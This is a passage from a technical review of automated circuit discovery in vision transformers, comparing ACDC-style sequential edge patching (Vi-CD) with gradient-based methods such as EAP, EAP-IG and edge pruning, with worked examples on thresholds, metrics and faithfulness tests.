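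Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism. On normal sentences, the Name Mover Heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After replacement, the pattern was the same with the two names swapped, but after noise the heads attended to both names almost equally (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered the full logit difference under replacement but only about half under noise. This is fairly good evidence against using noise by default. Still, Zhang and Nanda don't call results obtained with noise illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave a sharper peak than noise.

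The vision evidence is coarser. Golovanevsky and colleagues patched whole blocks in BLIP and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about images. Early and middle MLP layers appeared important when they used matched images, but only the last MLP layer did when they used noise. In BLIP, images edited with Stable Diffusion gave patterns very similar to those from matched photographs. The comparison shows that the choice of corruption affects the result. It is weaker evidence of which result is right, because part of the case for matched images is that their results agree with earlier findings about middle layers in language models.

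These experiments all restored clean activations in a corrupted run. Vi-CD instead puts corrupted activations into a clean run, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the two methods test different things. Restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. If two heads both detect stripes and either one is enough, restoring one brings back the zebra prediction, but corrupting only one leaves it intact. Zhang and Nanda left the comparison between the two methods to later work, so their results may not apply to Vi-CD.

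Different edges don't always mean different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes 75 circuits for copying a sequence, found in five language models using prompts built from rarer or more common tokens. The edges differed with token frequency, but circuits found on one kind of prompt generally worked on the others. This experiment varied the prompts, not the method of corruption, but the same check would suit images. One could test a zebra circuit found with inpainted pairs by replacing the activations outside it with their averages. If its accuracy fell sharply, the inpainted backgrounds had probably been supplying evidence that the circuit lacked.

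## Searching for a circuit one edge at a time

Once the graph and image pairs are ready, a researcher has to decide which of ViT-B's 2,041 edges belong in the zebra circuit. Testing every subset is impossible because there are about $10^{614}$ of them. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) starts from the whole graph and removes edges one at a time, never putting one back. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues developed it for language models in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Vi-CD runs the same kind of search on vision transformers.

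### From the logits back to the image

For a zebra circuit, the search goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted images and store every component's output. Run it on the clean images to get the predictions that the circuit should reproduce.
2. Start at the logits, the last receiver in the graph, and pick one incoming edge.
3. Replace that edge's contribution with the stored corrupted value, leave the other edges as they are, and run the clean images again.
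4. Compare the result with the one just before the replacement. If the change is below a threshold, remove the edge for good, so that it carries the corrupted value in all later tests. Otherwise restore it.
5. After the receiver's last incoming edge, move to the next receiver back towards the image, and continue on the reduced graph.

Every edge's indicator in the patched-input formula given earlier starts at 1. Testing the edge from $u$ to $v$ means setting its indicator to 0, which changes the input of $v$ by exactly $z'_u - z_u$, the sender's corrupted output minus its current one. This changes the output of $v$, and the change reaches later components through the remaining outgoing edges of $v$.

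Because the search runs backwards, everything upstream of a receiver is still intact when the search reaches it. At the MLP block of layer 9, for example, the search has so far removed edges only into later receivers, so all the senders to that block still produce their clean outputs. When the search later removes an edge into layer 4, some outputs of layer 4 change. Those changes reach layer 9 and the logits only along surviving edges. If an MLP block has already lost all its outgoing edges, changes to its input cannot affect the logits. Removing its incoming edges therefore produces a measured change of zero, so the search removes them too.

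Conversely, a head may keep an outgoing edge but lose all its inputs, because each mattered too little to pass the threshold. The head then produces its corrupted output whatever the photograph shows, so keeping its outgoing edge makes no difference. Conmy and colleagues therefore deleted every edge in their indirect-object circuit that did not lie on a path from the input.

### Three senders and one logit

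Suppose three senders feed the zebra logit directly, and the threshold is 0.3.

| Sender | Contribution, clean | Contribution, corrupted | Drop when patched | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Remove |
| Second | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Keep |
| Third | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Remove |

On the clean image, the contributions add up to a logit of 4.2. Removing the first edge by patching it lowers the logit to 4.1. Removing the second lowers it to 1.6, so the search restores that edge. Removing the third leaves the logit at 4.0, and the finished circuit contains only the second edge.

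The third sender contributes five times as much as the first, but the search removes its edge too, because almost all of its contribution remains in the image without the zebra. The sender might represent grass. If the search replaced contributions with zero instead, patching the third edge would lower the score by 1.0 and the search would keep the edge. The one-edge circuit's score of 4.0 also includes 1.0 from corrupted contributions, which is the background evidence that inpainted images leave in place.

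The drops are additive here because the senders feed the logit directly and the example ignores LayerNorm. For edges further back, other heads and MLP blocks lie between the receiver and the logits, so removing two edges can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

### Many small losses

The threshold limits how much the logit can drop at each removal, but it doesn't limit the total drop. If there were twenty senders like the first one, removing each would lower the logit by 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.3. The search would therefore remove all twenty, lowering the logit by 2.

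ACDC normally measures the change with KL divergence, which compares the full model's output probabilities $p_k$ with the reduced graph's probabilities $q_k$:

$$D(G\,\|\,H) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $G$ is the full model and $H$ the current graph. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. ACDC removes an edge if

$$D(G\,\|\,H_{\mathrm{new}}) - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

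where $H_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the current graph without that edge. The search starts at a divergence of zero, so after $N$ removals the total must be below $N\tau$. With thousands of edges, that limit is too loose to be of any use.

Conmy and colleagues ran the search on a four-layer language model with no MLP blocks that fills in argument names in Python documentation. Their results show how much the threshold matters:

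| Graph | Edges | KL divergence | Mean logit difference, right minus wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| KL search, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| KL search, threshold 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Logit-difference search, threshold 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

At the higher KL threshold, $N\tau$ is about 128, a hundred times the divergence at the end of the search. The 34-edge circuit closely matches the one that earlier researchers found by hand, but its logit difference is negative, so on average it scores a wrong name above the correct one. The handmade circuit, with 37 edges, does almost as badly, with a logit difference of −1.6. A circuit can evidently contain the components that people consider important and still be too small to perform the task.

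### Vi-CD's settings

Żukowska and colleagues use 128 images per class and score each edge in Vi-CD by the target logit difference, which is how far patching the edge moves the logit of the correct class. They tune the threshold for each class to find the smallest circuit that retains more than 80% of the model's performance. This compensates for the lack of a limit on the total loss, but it also means that a score just above 80% partly reflects the tuning.

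For ViT-B, the thresholds range from 0.0164 for miniature poodle to 0.0715 for garbage truck, with zebra at 0.0551. For OpenCLIP they are far lower, at 0.000457 for zebra and most other classes, probably because its scores are on a smaller scale. OpenCLIP's logits are dot products between image and text vectors, and if both vectors have length 1, every score lies between −1 and 1.

A poodle edge in ViT-B can therefore enter its circuit with less than a third of the effect that a zebra edge needs. One class may have a larger circuit than another because its threshold is lower rather than because its computation is more complicated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* partly avoids this problem in language models by choosing one threshold for each model, though a fixed threshold can leave some circuits less faithful than others.

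Żukowska and colleagues also limit each run to 900 visited nodes. ViT-B's graph has only 170 nodes, counting the shared attention inputs, so the limit can matter only if the search revisits nodes or counts units smaller than nodes. If it counted edge tests, the search would stop before testing half of the 2,041 edges, which would conflict with their statement that Vi-CD patches each edge at least once.

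Their description of the threshold is also inconsistent. In the main text, Vi-CD removes edges whose effect is below the threshold, as ACDC does. The appendix reverses this, keeping edges below the threshold and removing those above it. This is almost certainly a slip. In the example with three senders, the appendix's rule would keep the first and third edges and drop the second, leaving the zebra logit at 1.7 instead of 4.0. The ACDC paper contains a similar error. Its general removal rule subtracts the two scores in the opposite order from its algorithm. Taken literally, the general rule would remove every edge the task depends on. Anyone implementing Vi-CD should check the latest version of the paper or the code.

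### KL divergence or the target logit

In language models, the evidence mostly favours KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's edges with circuits that researchers had already found by hand. Varying the threshold gives a curve of correctly recovered edges against wrongly included ones, and the area under it is 1 for perfect recovery.

| Task | KL divergence | The task's own measure |
|---|---|---|
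| Argument names in documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Completing a span of years | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Identifying the indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 |

The task's own measure is a logit difference for the first and third tasks and a difference in probability for the second. A search can push such measures above the full model's value. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the correct name, so removing them looks like an improvement. On the indirect-object task, some of the resulting circuits scored higher than the model they were supposed to explain, with logit differences above 15 compared with about 4 for the full model.

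One remedy is to reward a circuit for matching the model's logit difference rather than for exceeding it. But then the same edge can look useful while the circuit is below the model's value and harmful once it is above, so whether the search keeps the edge depends on when it gets there. In one early run, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, which included values both below and above the full model's. Another remedy is to keep every edge that changes the score a lot in either direction. On the indirect-object task, this recovered the known circuit even less accurately than the plain logit difference did.

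KL divergence also has a problem, because it changes very little when the model's prediction is confident. In a classifier with only two classes, zebra and horse, suppose patching an edge cuts zebra's logit lead from 10 to 8. The probability of zebra stays above 99.9%, and the KL divergence is only about 0.0002. If patching cuts the lead from 2 to 0, the same two-logit loss gives a divergence of about 0.33. An average KL divergence over 128 photographs therefore gives most weight to the few on which the model is unsure, whereas a logit criterion counts a two-logit loss the same on every photograph.

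A criterion that uses only the zebra logit, on the other hand, misses edges that support the prediction by lowering the logits of other classes. If an edge only lowers the horse logit, patching it doesn't change the zebra logit, so the search removes the edge. KL divergence would reflect the change in the horse probability, but also shifts between, say, horse and cow that have little to do with recognising zebras.

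Żukowska and colleagues compared KL divergence and the target logit as criteria on both vision models, trying 15 thresholds in each setting. For OpenCLIP, the thresholds ranged from 0.00000005 to 0.00002 for KL divergence and from 0.0001 to 0.001 for the target logit. For ViT-B, the ranges were 0.00000005 to 0.2 and 0.005 to 0.1. After plotting the circuits' accuracy and size, they chose the target logit, explaining that it is a single number "aligned with the model's decision boundary". KL divergence is also a single number, so only the alignment with the decision boundary distinguishes the target logit. They present the comparison as plots without stating a margin, and it is unclear which circuits the plots cover, because the text describes class circuits and the caption describes typographic ones. The results support their choice for Vi-CD but are not enough to show that logits are generally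 the better criterion for images.

### How reliable the search is

Handmade circuits are an imperfect standard because their makers may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones. Conmy and colleagues therefore also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from programs, for which they knew the correct edges exactly. ACDC's success depended on the replacement values. With zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly, but with values from other inputs, the area under the curve was 0.679 for one and 0.200 for the other. On the indirect-object circuit, corrupted sentences worked better than zeros. The area under the curve there, using KL divergence, was 0.869 with corrupted sentences and 0.539 with zeros.

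They also ran the search on a copy of the trained model whose weights had been scrambled so that it could no longer perform the task. The circuits ACDC found in the scrambled model were much worse at reproducing the trained model's predictions. This is reassuring, because if they had been equally good, ACDC's circuits would be weak evidence of how the trained model performs the task.

In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) call ACDC's results relatively poor. Atkinson sees ACDC's value in the idea that researchers can automate the search and judge it against known circuits. That comparison is harder to make for vision transformers, since nobody has worked out a class circuit by hand to compare with Vi-CD's.

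The threshold also determines which kinds of components appear. At a KL threshold of 0.0575, ACDC's indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small contained nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, but it lacked the heads that work against the right answer. At a threshold of 0.00398, the circuit had 443 edges and included those heads, along with several that Wang and colleagues had not listed. The extra heads could be errors or real parts of the mechanism that the manual search missed.

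### The cost of testing every edge

Atkinson and Prakash point out that each edge needs its own run of the model, so a larger model needs more runs, and each run takes longer. Finding one circuit for one class by testing all of Vi-CD's 2,041 edges on 128 images takes about 261,000 single-image passes through ViT-B. Finding a circuit for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about 261 million passes.

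The tests also have to run in sequence, because each one starts from the graph left by earlier removals. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) therefore calculates ACDC's compute from the number of edges it examines along its particular path and the compute each one takes. A strict threshold that keeps few edges can shorten that path, because whole components drop out and their inputs need no tests. Conmy and colleagues reported that a run on the indirect-object task took 8 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, with 50 sentences and a graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. Larger experiments that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

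The layers before the receiver are still in their clean state, so an implementation that stores their outputs can start at the receiver and run only the rest of the model. Tests therefore take less compute when the receiver is in a later layer. Most edges in ViT-B's graph enter late layers, so by simple counting, starting at the receiver would cut the number of layers to run to about a third of the total.

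Removing several edges at once also reduces computation. Khadka trained an agent that cuts up to 30 edges of GPT-2 small and then measures the damage with a single run, but it did not match a separate search for each task on circuit size or computation. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), which calls ACDC an "expensive greedy search", replaces the individual tests with gradient-based optimisation. Żukowska and colleagues still test edges individually, because the gradient methods they tried on ViT-B and OpenCLIP needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy.

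### Why the order of visits matters

The graph's structure requires the search to visit later receivers before earlier ones, but the search can test the senders at each receiver in any order. If two senders do the same job, that order can determine which one the search keeps.

Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer to show this. Two heads each output 1, and an MLP block computes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y)$$

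where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $x$ and $y$ are the heads' outputs. The result is 1 if either head is active. When the search sets $x$ to 0, the result stays at 1, so it removes that edge. When it then sets $y$ to 0, the result falls to 0, so it keeps the second edge. Had it started with $y$, it would have kept $x$. If two heads in ViT-B both detect stripes and either is enough, Vi-CD can likewise return a circuit with only one of them.

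By default, ACDC tests senders in later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. On a task that involves continuing a repeated sequence, Conmy and colleagues got better results by reversing the order of the heads. Head numbers are arbitrary, since renumbering a layer's heads along with their weights doesn't change the model's computation. Yet in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), reordering the heads in a layer changed the circuit that ACDC found. The quality of the circuits fell only slightly, as one would expect if the model contains interchangeable parts.

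To deal with the effect of order, *LAWFUL* (2026) adds components until the circuit performs well enough, then prunes it in eight random orders and keeps the smallest result. Eight full searches of Vi-CD's graph would take 16,328 runs, about half as many as one search of GPT-2 small's graph with separate queries, keys and values. Keeping only the smallest circuit would still leave out one of the two stripe-detecting heads. Keeping every edge that survives in at least one order would be more likely to include both, but the circuit would be larger.

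## Faster searches with gradients and learned masks

Vi-CD needs a separate run of ViT-B for every edge it tests. Gradients can be used to find the edges that matter with less computation. The gradient of the zebra logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit changes as that activation changes, and a single backward pass computes it for every activation in the network. Some methods use gradients to estimate each edge's effect, then keep the edges with the largest estimates. Others use them to train a set of switches, one per edge or node, until most switches are off and the model still makes the same predictions. Both approaches compare well with testing edges one by one in language models, but the gradient estimates have done much worse in vision transformers.

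### Scoring every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP). Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ adds $z'_u - z_u$, the sender's corrupted output minus its clean one, to the input of $v$. Write $M$ for the zebra logit as a function of that input, $x_v$. For a small change, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

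$$M(x_v + z'_u - z_u) \approx M(x_v) + (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

The last term is the EAP score of the edge, where $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient at the receiver's input on the clean image. Suppose the vectors had only two entries, with the sender's output changing by (−2, 1) and a gradient of (0.5, 0.2) at the receiver's input. The score would be −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = −0.8, so patching the edge should lower the zebra logit by about 0.8.

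A forward pass on the corrupted image gives every $z'_u$, one on the clean image gives every $z_u$, and one backward pass gives the gradients. Vi-CD's graph has only 25 receivers (twelve attention inputs, twelve MLP blocks and the logits), so all 2,041 edge scores come from multiplying stored vectors. For 128 image pairs, this takes 384 passes, compared with about 261,000 for testing each edge separately. Syed and colleagues average each score over the pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top $k$. ACDC tests each edge at most once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so Syed and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that ACDC's computation grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

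The estimate is exact only if the logit changes linearly as the activation moves from its clean to its corrupted value. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with actual patching effects in the small model that completes Python documentation and found a weak relationship ($R^2$ = 0.27). For the edge with the largest error, the measured effect flattened out as the activation moved toward its corrupted value, so the slope at the clean value overstated the total change.

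Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of this error to the layers after the patched component. If patching changes an activation by $\delta$, the true effect minus the estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the output measure. In three families of language models, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang therefore compute the quadratic term for the whole network, which takes one extra backward pass per component, and add it to the estimate. A version that does this in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

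EAP also fails with KL divergence, the measure that worked best for ACDC. On the clean run, the model's divergence from itself is zero. Because this is the lowest possible value, the gradient is also zero, and every edge scores zero.

### Averaging gradients between two images

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov designed EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to deal with gradients that vanish at the clean input. It keeps EAP's product but averages the gradient over $m$ inputs that lie between the corrupted and the clean one:

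$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the embedded clean and corrupted inputs. In a language model, these blends don't correspond to any sentence, because no word is halfway between "Mary" and "John". In ViT-B, the patch embedding is a linear function of the pixels, so each blend is the embedding of an image, a cross-fade between the zebra photograph and the inpainted one. The zebra in it is partly transparent, so it still doesn't look like an ordinary photograph.

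Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$, which takes about 11 passes per image pair instead of three. Because most of the blends differ from the clean input, EAP-IG also works with KL divergence.

To see what the averaging changes, suppose two senders, $a$ and $b$, feed an output equal to $\min(3, a+b)$. Both senders equal 3 on the clean image and 0 on the corrupted one. On the clean image their sum is 6, far above the cap of 3, so a small change in either doesn't affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and EAP scores both edges 0.

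Along the path from corrupted to clean, the sum rises from 0 to 6. The gradient is 1 until the sum reaches 3, halfway along the path, and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5. EAP-IG therefore gives each edge a score of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, ignoring the sign of the effect. The two scores add up to 3, the whole difference between the clean and corrupted outputs. With only five steps, two of the five gradients are 1, so each edge scores 1.2.

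Sequential patching removes the edge from $a$, which leaves the output at 3, and then keeps the edge from $b$. It treats the two interchangeable heads in Conmy and colleagues' tiny transformer the same way.

| Method | Effect of the edge from $a$ | Effect of the edge from $b$ | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0 | 0 | Neither edge |
| Patching each edge separately | 0 | 0 | Neither edge |
| EAP-IG | 1.5 | 1.5 | Both edges |
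| Sequential patching | 0 | 3 | The edge from $b$ |

EAP's scores exactly match the effect of patching a single edge, since patching either edge changes nothing while the other is intact. A better estimate of that effect, such as Zhang and Wang's, would therefore not help here. EAP-IG finds the pair because it measures a different quantity. Its circuit is larger than necessary, since either edge alone would produce the full output, but it has the advantage of including both copies of the mechanism.

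Attention heads can saturate in a similar way. If a head puts 99% of its attention on one striped patch, the derivative of that attention weight with respect to its pre-softmax score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. The gradient is tiny even if replacing the head's whole input would shift its attention to other patches.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small and found that its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Its scores also correlated more strongly with real patching effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, although its total error was not consistently smaller. The two methods differed most on subject–verb agreement and on naming the category a word belongs to. For subject–verb agreement, EAP selected many heads without selecting any of their inputs. Hanna and colleagues delete such heads, which left EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty.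 EAP-IG avoided this problem by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

Averaging did not close the gap with real patching on the indirect-object task when the measure was logit difference. Circuits built from real patching effects quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6.

### Learning which connections to keep

Neither gradient method runs the reduced model before choosing the edges. Edge Pruning does, thousands of times if necessary, while it trains the whole selection at once. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* starts from the patched-input formula but lets each edge's indicator take any value between 0 and 1. At 0.7, the receiver gets 70% of the sender's current output and 30% of its corrupted output. The model's own weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the indicators, which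 serve as a mask over the edges, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

The first term is the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model and the masked model. In the other two terms, $s$ is the share of edges removed so far and $t$ is a target that rises during training. The method also learns a switch for every node, because training with edge switches alone had trouble reaching very small circuits. After training, the method keeps or removes each edge by comparing its value with a cutoff such as 0.5.

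Random sampling during training pushes the mask values towards exactly 0 or 1. Without sampling, training could set both mask values in the saturated pair to 0.5. The output would still be min(3, 1.5 + 1.5) = 3, but the cutoff would then keep both edges or remove both. With sampling, if each edge is independently switched fully on with probability 0.5 and off otherwise, the average output is 2.25, because both edges are off a quarter of the time. Always keeping one edge and removing the other gives 3 with the same average number of edges, so sampling pushes training towards the one-edge circuit.

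On GPT-2 small, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges on a version of the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates. On the single-template version, the methods were closer, and Edge Pruning did better only for very small circuits. It also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and found circuits with fewer than about 1,550 edges that matched the full model's performance at evaluating logical expressions. Its main drawback is memory use, because every receiver gets its own mixture of clean and corrupted outputs, so the software must store all earlier outputs separately instead of one running sum.

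Zhang trained similar switches on DeiT-III, but for 74,160 nodes instead of edges. Each node $i$ has a learned number $m_i$ and belongs to the circuit if $m_i > 0$. For class $c$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{CE}\big(s^m(x),\, y(x)\big) + \lambda\sum_i \sigma(m_i)$$

The pair $s^m(x)$ contains the masked model's logit for class $c$ and its highest logit for any other class. The target $y(x)$ is 1 if the full model predicts $c$ for that image and 0 otherwise, regardless of the correct label, so correcting the full model's mistakes doesn't reduce the loss. CE is cross-entropy. For a photograph that the full model classifies as a zebra, it is 0.13 when the masked model's zebra logit is 2 above its highest other logit, 0.69 when the two are equal, and 2.13 when the zebra logit is 2 below. The second term uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to give a smooth count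 of the nodes kept, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each.

Zhang trained a circuit for each of 100 classes, using equal numbers of images from the class and from other classes. The circuits made the same decision as their models on about 90% of validation images (50 of each kind), compared with at most 68% for random circuits of the same size. Because half the images come from other classes, a circuit that always predicted "zebra" would do badly. The method also doesn't need inpainted images, since it uses mean ablation.

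### Relevance, decomposition and hybrids

Relevance patching works like EAP but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing a prediction back through the network. *RelP* (2025) reports that, in experiments on eight language models, this method approximated real patching effects more closely than attribution patching did, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

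Contextual decomposition, from *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), uses no gradients. It splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and carries both forward through the network, as Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It needs only clean inputs, which would be a considerable advantage for images because good corrupted images are difficult to make.

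Hybrid methods use a fast estimate to discard most edges and a slower method to choose among the rest. Syed and colleagues improved EAP's results on the documentation task by running ACDC on the edges it had selected. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, combined EAP with Edge Pruning on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, removing about 94% of edges in each case:

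| Method | Accuracy against the handmade circuit | Logit difference | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 seconds |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning, with little loss in performance. A hybrid can only work if the first stage keeps the edges that the second stage needs, so Gu and colleagues set EAP's threshold low. A strict threshold discards some of the S-Inhibition Heads, which individually receive low scores but matter together. The evidence comes from one task in one small model.

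### Vi-CD against the gradient methods

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with EAP, EAP-IG and random pruning on ViT-B and OpenCLIP. They ran all the methods on Vi-CD's simplified graph and used the target logit as the measure for the gradient methods. For each circuit, they recorded the share of edges kept and the accuracy on images of the target class when all edges outside the circuit were ablated.

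On ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. EAP-IG needed far more edges for similar accuracy, and EAP did little better than random pruning at any size. On OpenCLIP, Vi-CD again did well with very small circuits, while the other methods had low accuracy until they kept many more edges. Using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference to EAP-IG, so averaging gradients over too few steps is unlikely to explain its results.

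Vi-CD's advantage over EAP-IG is approximately tenfold according to the results section, but "up to" tenfold according to the introduction and discussion, which is the safer claim. If Vi-CD keeps 8% of ViT-B's edges, about 163, a tenfold gap means EAP-IG needs about 1,630, or 80% of the graph. A hybrid that used EAP-IG to remove edges before running Vi-CD would then save only about a fifth of Vi-CD's tests, unless it removed more edges and lost accuracy before Vi-CD's search began.

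The number of classes is less clear. The main text describes circuits for "each ImageNet class", which would mean 1,000 classes, but the appendix says the class circuits cover Imagenette, a subset of ten easily classified ImageNet classes. The appendix also lists thresholds for 20 classes, which are those ten plus a zebra, a cat and eight dog breeds. The benchmark therefore probably covers ten classes, or 20 at most. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only ten classes, but harder classes might need larger circuits.

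EAP may have failed partly because the two images differ so much. In the error formula, doubling $\delta$ doubles the estimate but quadruples the quadratic error. Swapping one name in a sentence changes a single token, whereas painting out a zebra changes dozens of patches. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

The benchmark also leaves out learned masks, which were the strongest competitors to ACDC in language models. It shows only that sequential patching beats two faster methods, both gradient rankings, on vision transformers.

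### Why the language results point the other way

Syed and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion for language models. They measured how well EAP and ACDC recovered the edges of circuits that people had identified by hand. EAP had the largest area under the curve on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. But they didn't run the recovered circuits in this test, so a method can find most of the hand-identified edges and still miss one that the model needs, as happened with EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement.

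The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) does run the circuits, and it also favours faster methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on language tasks including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, using models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Attribution methods and learned masks did best. MIB measures a circuit's faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(N) - M(\varnothing)}$$

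where $M$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. This rewards a circuit for reproducing the size of the model's margin, whereas accuracy counts only whether the right class comes first. The two measures can rank circuits in opposite orders. Take two invented circuits tested on two zebra photographs, with a margin of 0 when everything is ablated:

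| | Zebra's lead, first photograph | Zebra's lead, second photograph | Accuracy | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| Circuit P | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.1 |
| Circuit Q | 20 | −1 | 50% | 0.95 |

P would score higher than Q on Żukowska and colleagues' measure but lower on MIB's. Żukowska and colleagues' measure uses only images of the target class, so if that class were zebras, a circuit that labeled every image "zebra" would get a perfect score.

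EAP and EAP-IG usually rank edges by absolute score, which keeps edges that lower the zebra logit. Hanna and colleagues do this deliberately to describe the whole mechanism, and note that keeping only helpful edges would give circuits that perform better. On a test of accuracy, harmful edges make a circuit larger and less accurate. Mueller and colleagues use a separate score for each aim. The average of $f$ over circuit sizes rewards performance, while the average distance of $f$ from 1 penalises a circuit for exceeding the model's performance as well as for falling short of it.

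Averaging over sizes hides some differences between small circuits, because circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for about 90% of the range. If one method becomes faithful at 0.5% of edges and another at 5%, their average distances from 1 differ by at most 0.045, assuming $f$ stays between 0 and 1. If they become faithful at 8% and 80% instead, the difference could be as large as 0.72. MIB's scores could therefore hide a tenfold advantage among very small language circuits, but probably not one like Vi-CD's on ViT-B.

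Scoring is thus only part of the explanation, because the models, inputs and graphs also differ. Even small changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model can greatly change faithfulness scores, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Running Vi-CD, EAP-IG and learned masks on the same ViT-B circuits, and scoring each with both accuracy and MIB's $f$, would show how much of the disagreement comes from scoring.

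A later competition on MIB suggests another candidate for that comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants did particularly well by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects.

### Software

Żukowska and colleagues built their gradient baselines on Prisma, a vision library that Joseph helped develop. It loads more than 75 configurations of pretrained models, including ordinary vision transformers, CLIP and video models. According to *Prisma* (2025), the library keeps the naming conventions of TransformerLens, a widely used library for language models, so that researchers can move code between the two.

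Researchers studying language models have more ready-made tools for circuit discovery than those studying vision models. Miller and colleagues released a library with fast implementations of many kinds of ablation and several search algorithms. Seth and colleagues at the company Lexsi Labs built CircuitKIT, which offers 13 algorithms, including ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and contextual decomposition. They tested six of these across four families of language models and the other seven only on the indirect-object task in GPT-2. CircuitKIT loads its models through TransformerLens, so researchers would need to adapt its methods for ViT-B, much as Żukowska and colleagues did for EAP and EAP-IG.

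## Testing whether a circuit is faithful

Suppose a search returns 150 of ViT-B's 2,041 edges, and the model still labels 95% of zebra photographs correctly when all the other edges are ablated. The 150 edges are evidently enough to label those photographs correctly. But the full model may not need them, 150 other edges might work equally well, and the reduced model might also label horses as zebras. A circuit can pass a test for one of these problems and fail a test for another.

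### Four questions and how to measure them

| Question | Measures | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the circuit sufficient? | Accuracy kept, recovered logit difference | Whether the model needs it |
| Is it necessary? | Accuracy after ablating the circuit and keeping the rest | Whether every part of it matters |
| Is it better than a random choice of the same size? | Scores of random circuits | Whether a smaller circuit would do |
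| Does it give the same answers as the model? | KL divergence, Cohen's kappa | Whether it reaches them in the same way |

Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability. In a classifier with two classes, a circuit that lowers the probability of zebra from 99% to 60% loses no accuracy, but its KL divergence from the full model is 0.46.

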